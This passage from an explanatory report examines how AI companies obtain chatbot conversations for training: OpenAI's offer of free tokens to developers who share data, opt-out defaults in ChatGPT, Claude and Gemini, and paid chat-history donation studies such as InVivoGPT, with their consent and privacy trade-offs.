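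She also can't turn off sharing herself, because only the organisation's owners can change the setting. OpenAI's page describes no way for an app's customers to withdraw their messages. She could ask the app's maker to delete her conversation, but that might not remove OpenAI's copy. Her friend has even less control, since he doesn't know about the app or its arrangement with OpenAI.

OpenAI asks organisations not to share sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. The maker of the homework app cannot promise that, because it doesn't know what students will paste in. It could filter each message before sending it, but filters make mistakes, and one strict enough to stop every medical letter would also stop many harmless questions about hospitals.

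A more reliable solution is for the maker to put its own tests in one project and its customers' messages in another, and share only the first. The free tokens then cover only the tests. Most of a popular app's traffic is customers' messages, so the maker would save the most money by sharing those, even though it has less right to share them than its own tests.

Enterprise organisations cannot share inputs and outputs in this way, and neither can those with Zero Data Retention, whose traffic OpenAI does not store. These organisations presumably have the strictest duties of confidentiality. A small app developer with no lawyer is more likely to be eligible, and the saving matters more to them.

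### Free chatbots, where training is the default

OpenAI treats individuals differently from organisations. According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may use conversations from the free version of ChatGPT and the paid Plus and Pro versions for training, unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Someone without an account can turn it off too, but only for that browser.

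Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. Anthropic used to require users to opt in. In August 2025 it announced that, from October, it would use their chats unless they switched this off. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, traced the change in the company's privacy policy. Anthropic describes the policy more gently in *Is my data used for model training?*, which says that it uses chats if "you choose to allow us". Google's setting for the Gemini chatbot is called Keep Activity. Google (2025) stated that the setting, which then had another name, was on by default for adults and that users under 18 could choose to turn it on.

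Turning the setting off does not end every use of the conversations, as these pages and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) make clear:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats kept out of training without changing the setting | temporary chats | incognito chats | temporary chats |
| If the user rates an answer after opting out | the whole conversation may go into training | the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | the company may use the last 24 hours of chats and keep them for up to three years |
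| Other uses after opting out | training on sessions in a special security programme | training of safety systems on flagged conversations | human review for safety; improving services with anonymised data |

A user who has opted out may not expect that clicking a thumbs-down button sends the whole conversation. If the student clicked it to complain about a bad summary of the letter, she would send the letter too.

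Opting out also comes too late for some conversations. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also stops using stored chats, but they remain in models it has already trained and in training that has already begun, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Google has people review some chats and keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but that would not help the friend if his name was in the letter.

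Strictly speaking, these free chatbots do not trade access for logs. Since August 2026, free ChatGPT users have had unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced, and they keep this access if they turn off training. Training is also on by default for people who pay for Plus or Pro, so it can't simply be what users give in exchange for free access. Developers, however, lose their free tokens if they turn off sharing.

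The developers' programme respects the developer's consent better, because the developer has to opt in, but it may leave a customer worse off. If the student uses ChatGPT directly, training is on by default, but she can find the setting and turn it off. If she uses the homework app, OpenAI's default protects her until the app's owner accepts the offer, and after that she can do nothing except stop using the app. Who controls the setting matters to her as much as how it was set at the start.

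In the European Union and Britain, Google cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training on Gemini chats, so it does not need users to agree first, though they can object. It asks for consent only for certain features, such as using audio recordings to improve its services.

### Other rewards for sharing data

OpenAI also runs up to seven evaluations a week for free for organisations that share them with the company. An evaluation is a set of test tasks with a way to grade the answers. It shows OpenAI what a customer wants from a model and where the model falls short, while an ordinary log often shows only the question and the reply.

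In September 2026, organisations that shared their data when fine-tuning o4-mini, a small reasoning model, could use the resulting model at half price. They paid $2 instead of $4 per million input tokens and $8 instead of $16 per million output tokens. OpenAI was already closing its fine-tuning service, and by late November its price list no longer included the model.

Daybreak, the security programme in the table, offers a different kind of reward: it lets approved users do sensitive security work that OpenAI restricts. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may train on the content to strengthen its safeguards against misuse, even if the user has turned training off elsewhere. The user cannot pay more to keep these conversations out of training. Arena also reserves the right to use its users' conversations commercially.

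### What outsiders cannot learn

OpenAI has not said how many organisations take part in the programme. One that used both quotas in full would send and receive about 4 billion tokens a year. The version of WildChat that ran to November 2023 contained about 1 billion, judging by its average message lengths. The organisation's total would count earlier messages again each time the software resent them, but a few dozen busy participants could still produce more text than WildChat did.

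The text would probably differ from WildChat's, because an API is meant for automated requests, which WildChat attracted by accident. Many of the shared logs may therefore consist of one template repeated with new contents, such as product reviews to sort or invoices to read. Others may be customers' conversations with small apps, including companions and homework helpers. If the forum member was right about how OpenAI selects organisations, OpenAI's preferences also shape the collection. Nobody outside the company can check any of this, or measure how much of the traffic is toxic or contains personal information.

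Outsiders also cannot tell how much the data improves OpenAI's models, or whether data is OpenAI's main benefit from the offer. The offer may pay for itself partly by keeping developers as customers. In 2025, one developer who had not received it complained on the forum that they were spending the money on other companies' models instead.

The same uncertainty applies to consumer chats. Jennifer King, who studies AI and privacy at Stanford, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't know what companies remove from conversations or how they clean them before training. King advises people to delete all personal information from medical files before uploading them. That is good advice for the student, and it would help her friend more than any setting the student could change afterwards.

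OpenAI doesn't explain on its offer page why it keeps the logs private, but it has good reason to. The organisations agreed to share their traffic with OpenAI, and the permissions they confirmed cover OpenAI's own use. Publishing the messages would go well beyond those permissions and expose customers who may not know that OpenAI has their messages. Anthropic likewise did not give its outside researchers the text of Claude conversations. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep logs private, since a competitor could train on them too.

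Neither reason applies strongly to basic statistics. Without revealing any messages, OpenAI could publish the number of participating organisations, the share of traffic that comes from apps with customers, and the results of an audit of how those customers gave permission.

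## InVivoGPT: paying people for conversations they already had

From July 2025 to January 2026, Karnam, Dash and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users to donate their chat histories. They call the collection InVivoGPT and describe it in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026).

### From the export button to the researchers

The researchers recruited the donors through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They relied on the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which requires companies to give people a copy of the personal data they hold about them. ChatGPT has an export button for such requests. ODISSEI, a Dutch research infrastructure for the social sciences, notes that the file usually arrives by email within minutes. The donors uploaded the file to the researchers' website and filled in a survey.

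Karnam and colleagues write that all 300 donors exercised their GDPR rights, but 149 of them lived in the United States, where European law would not normally entitle them to a copy of their data from an American company. They could take part because OpenAI also offers the export button outside Europe. Researchers who want chat histories from US residents therefore depend on OpenAI choosing to keep offering it there.

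Donors received $5 for their conversations, which were the only compulsory part. They could earn another $2 for the survey, $3 for other files (such as PDFs and images they had given ChatGPT), $1 for their list of shared links, and $1 for their ratings of answers, up to a total of $12.

In return, the researchers got 138,231 conversations with 825,672 turns, dating back to December 2022. At $5 a person, the conversations cost $1,500, not counting Prolific's fees or the work of building the website. That is about a cent per conversation and just under a fifth of a cent per turn, slightly more than WildChat's researchers paid OpenAI for an average turn on GPT-3.5 and far less than they paid for one on GPT-4. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) draws on the full histories of 36 American undergraduates, who received more, up to $20 each.

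### What changes when consent comes later

Unlike WildChat's users, InVivoGPT's donors had no reason to expect a researcher to read what they typed. Karnam and colleagues consider this the main advantage of their method, because people may behave differently when they know they are being observed.

The topics fit that argument. Health accounts for 10.1% of InVivoGPT conversations and mental health for 5.7%, compared with 4.1% and 2.0% in the WildChat sample that Mireshghallah and colleagues labelled. But the two studies defined their categories differently, and people may take health worries to the chatbot they use every day. The amount of erotica in WildChat shows that a publication notice does not inhibit everyone.

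When people donate past conversations, some of the embarrassment comes later, when they decide what to share. Someone with conversations she would hate to show can decline to take part, or delete them from her account before she exports the rest. Karnam and colleagues do not report how many people declined. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project on Prolific, in which 767 of the 2,884 eligible people (27%) donated their histories. Some of the others may have been put off more by the effort than by having to share their conversations.

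A donor can give better informed consent than a WildChat user because her conversations already exist and she can read them before she decides. She is unlikely to do so, though, because InVivoGPT's donors had an average of 2,752 turns each, which would take about 15 hours to reread at 20 seconds a turn.

People also forget what they have typed. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) offered 82 American adults a report on their own chatbot use in exchange for their chat histories. Some were surprised at how much they had disclosed.

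The exported file can contain things the donor never wrote. ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about a user for later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found 2,050 of these notes in the histories of 80 InVivoGPT donors. In 96% of cases, they found no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember anything. About half the notes contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. A donor could hand over such a note without knowing it existed.

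### How much control donors had

Karnam and colleagues told donors about the risks and obtained their explicit consent, but do not describe a way for donors to review their histories or remove individual conversations. The researchers did not collect the file containing each user's name, email address and phone number. They acknowledge that the conversations could still identify someone, and do not mention using software to mask names in the text.

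Other projects gave donors more protection. Fang and colleagues let people delete any part of their history before processing, then masked personal details and kept only the resulting analysis. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of personal questions people ask chatbots, used a tool to label each donor's conversations. The donor then downloaded a file of labels and usage rates and chose whether to send it to the researchers.

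For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program on each donor's computer removed names and contact details before the upload.

Each protection has a drawback for the researchers. If donors can delete conversations, the researchers don't know what is missing, though it probably includes the most sensitive material. If donors share only labels, nobody can check them against the text, which was also a problem for the outside researchers who worked with Anthropic.

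None of these methods involves asking for consent from other people whose information appears in the conversations. If the student had uploaded a photo of her friend's medical letter to ChatGPT, InVivoGPT would have paid her $3 for a set of files that included it. A review step would at least give her a chance to notice the letter and leave it out.

### Private data and later uses

Karnam and colleagues published their code for InVivoGPT but not the conversations, which they keep on secure servers, do not share with third parties, and will delete within three years of finishing the project. This protects donors much better than publication would, and far fewer people would read the friend's letter.

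The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check the results. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the conversations, and on a sample of 262 turns, 79% of its labels for personal data matched their own. Other researchers can't relabel the same text with a better model.

To use GPT-4o, the researchers also had to send the conversations back to OpenAI. They reasoned that OpenAI already had them, and used a type of account whose data OpenAI does not train on. Fang and colleagues also used OpenAI's models but accepted histories from Claude, so OpenAI processed conversations from a competitor's chatbot. OpenAI had agreed not to retain the conversations.

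Even private data can be used in ways donors did not foresee. Months after the donations, Sehgal and colleagues asked their 767 donors for their Prolific work records, and 425 provided them. They compared the times in these records with those in the ChatGPT conversations to see who had used ChatGPT to answer paid surveys. Of the 408 people with usable records, 68% had done so at least once, though in only 1% of all their submissions. For 61 submissions, the study's instructions had expressly forbidden using ChatGPT.

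The consent form for the second study did not mention the ChatGPT histories, only that the researchers might use a code to "connect your responses to prior research records". A university ethics board approved this, and a clearer notice might have driven away the people who had broken the rules. But a donor who agreed to share her conversations for one study is unlikely to have guessed that they would later help show whether she had cheated in others, so the consent process falls short on the test of asking people about a specific use.

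### What full histories can show

Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. Locations were the most common kind, followed closely by information about family and friends. The share of donors who disclosed something personal in a given month rose from 60–70% early on to more than 90% by mid-2025.

The InVivoGPT researchers did not run a toxicity classifier, so nobody can compare the dataset's toxicity with WildChat's. Role-play makes up 6.4% of conversations, but that category can include both erotica and harmless games.

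Estimates of how much health information the four-country collection contains depend on what is counted. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health data in 21.3% of conversations from 1,057 of the donors. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) classed 15,555 of all 202,590 conversations (7.7%) as about health. A conversation in which a user mentions her insomnia while asking for help with a work schedule could count in the first study but not in the second.

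Full histories also let researchers judge an answer against what the same person wrote earlier. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model rate the safety of ChatGPT's health advice, and it rated about one in five conversations high-risk. When they gave the model a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations, it rated about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe as high-risk. Advice to lift heavy weights, for example, may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone who mentioned recent surgery months before. The ratings came from a model rather than a doctor, and they measure possible risk, not injuries.

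Surveying donors adds information that anonymous logs lack. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, asked 766 donors to complete a standard depression questionnaire. On average, mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations among donors with at least moderate symptoms and 3.1% among the rest.

A donated history is still incomplete. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues studied the work records of 408 people, 76.5% of whom used another chatbot more than once a month, but did not collect those other conversations.

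### Why 461 and 1.8 are not comparable

Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with the newest release of WildChat, and with 300 of its most persistent users:

| Average | WildChat, all users | WildChat, 300 heavy users | InVivoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days of activity per user | 2.2 | 333 | 714 |
| Hours per conversation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 16.6 |

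The gap between 1.8 and 461 comes mostly from how the two studies counted and selected people. A WildChat "user" is a hashed IP address, so one person who held 461 conversations from 256 different addresses would appear as 256 users with an average of 1.8 conversations each. Programs that send requests from many addresses have the same effect. An InVivoGPT donor contributes everything saved in one account, regardless of which IP addresses she used.

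Donors also needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million addresses met those conditions. Karnam and colleagues picked 300 of them at random, and these averaged 418 conversations, close to the donors' 461. InVivoGPT therefore also comes from heavy users. The four-country study set no such minimum, and its median donor had 60 conversations, so more than half of its donors would have been ineligible for InVivoGPT.

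The difference in conversation length is more informative, because it remains when both groups are heavy users. ChatGPT saves conversations in users' accounts, so they can return to one weeks later. The 16.6 hours are therefore probably the time between the first and last message, not time spent typing. WildChat had no accounts for saving conversations, and some of its heavy "users" may have been programs that asked one question at a time.

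### Cash or free access

Ethics boards distinguish between fair payment for taking part in research and undue influence, an offer so attractive that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Under the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles for American research on people, a reward that is acceptable for most people can be an undue influence on someone especially vulnerable.

By that standard, $5 is a fairly safe offer for most people, because anyone who refuses it loses only a small sum and keeps her ChatGPT account. Refusing WildChat's terms meant losing free use of GPT-4. InVivoGPT's separate payments also let a donor keep her files private and still earn $7, while WildChat's agreement was all-or-nothing.

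Cash also has the advantage of being paid after the conversations have taken place. Free access rewards people while they are typing, and it can encourage them to disclose more, since describing an illness more fully may get them a more useful answer. A payment for old conversations cannot change what they wrote. It could tempt people to invent a history, but the requirement of 90 days of activity makes that a lot of work for $5.

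Cash is more persuasive to people who are short of it. Both Prolific and Clickworker, the site that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used, recruit people who do small online jobs for pay. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that the project behind the four-country collection set its payments above the local minimum wage. The minimum wage is a sensible reference for an hour's work, but it doesn't show what three years of private conversations are worth. A lower payment puts less pressure on poor donors but also gives them less for the same risk.

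Many people say no reward would be enough. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive. Respondents also rejected sharing other personal data, such as emails, for premium features worth $200. That offer was hypothetical, though, and more than a quarter of the eligible people in the Prolific project handed over their histories for a real one. Trust in the recipient may matter as much as the reward. Fang and colleagues found that people still hesitated after hearing about the masking and deletion, partly because they feared being judged.

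No one seems to have compared cash and free access directly. Researchers could ask everyone they invite how sensitive their conversations are and how badly they need the money, then randomly offer them $5, $20 or a free month of a paid chatbot for the same chat history. If the larger payment mainly persuaded poorer people with sensitive histories, that would be a sign of undue influence. If it raised participation about equally in every group, researchers could pay donors more without much worry.
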